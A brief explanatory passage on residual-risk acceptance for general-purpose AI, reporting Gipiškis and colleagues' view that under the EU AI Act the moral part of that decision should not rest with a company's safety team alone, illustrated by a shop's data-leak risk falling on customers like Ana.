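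Gipiškis and colleagues think the hardest step for general-purpose AI is deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that takes moral as well as technical judgement. They argue that, under the EU's AI Act, a company's safety team or managers should not make the moral part of that decision alone. With the access check, the shop would still have about a one in twenty chance each year of sending a customer's details to a stranger. If it added no further controls, the shop would save money, but customers like Ana would bear most of the risk.
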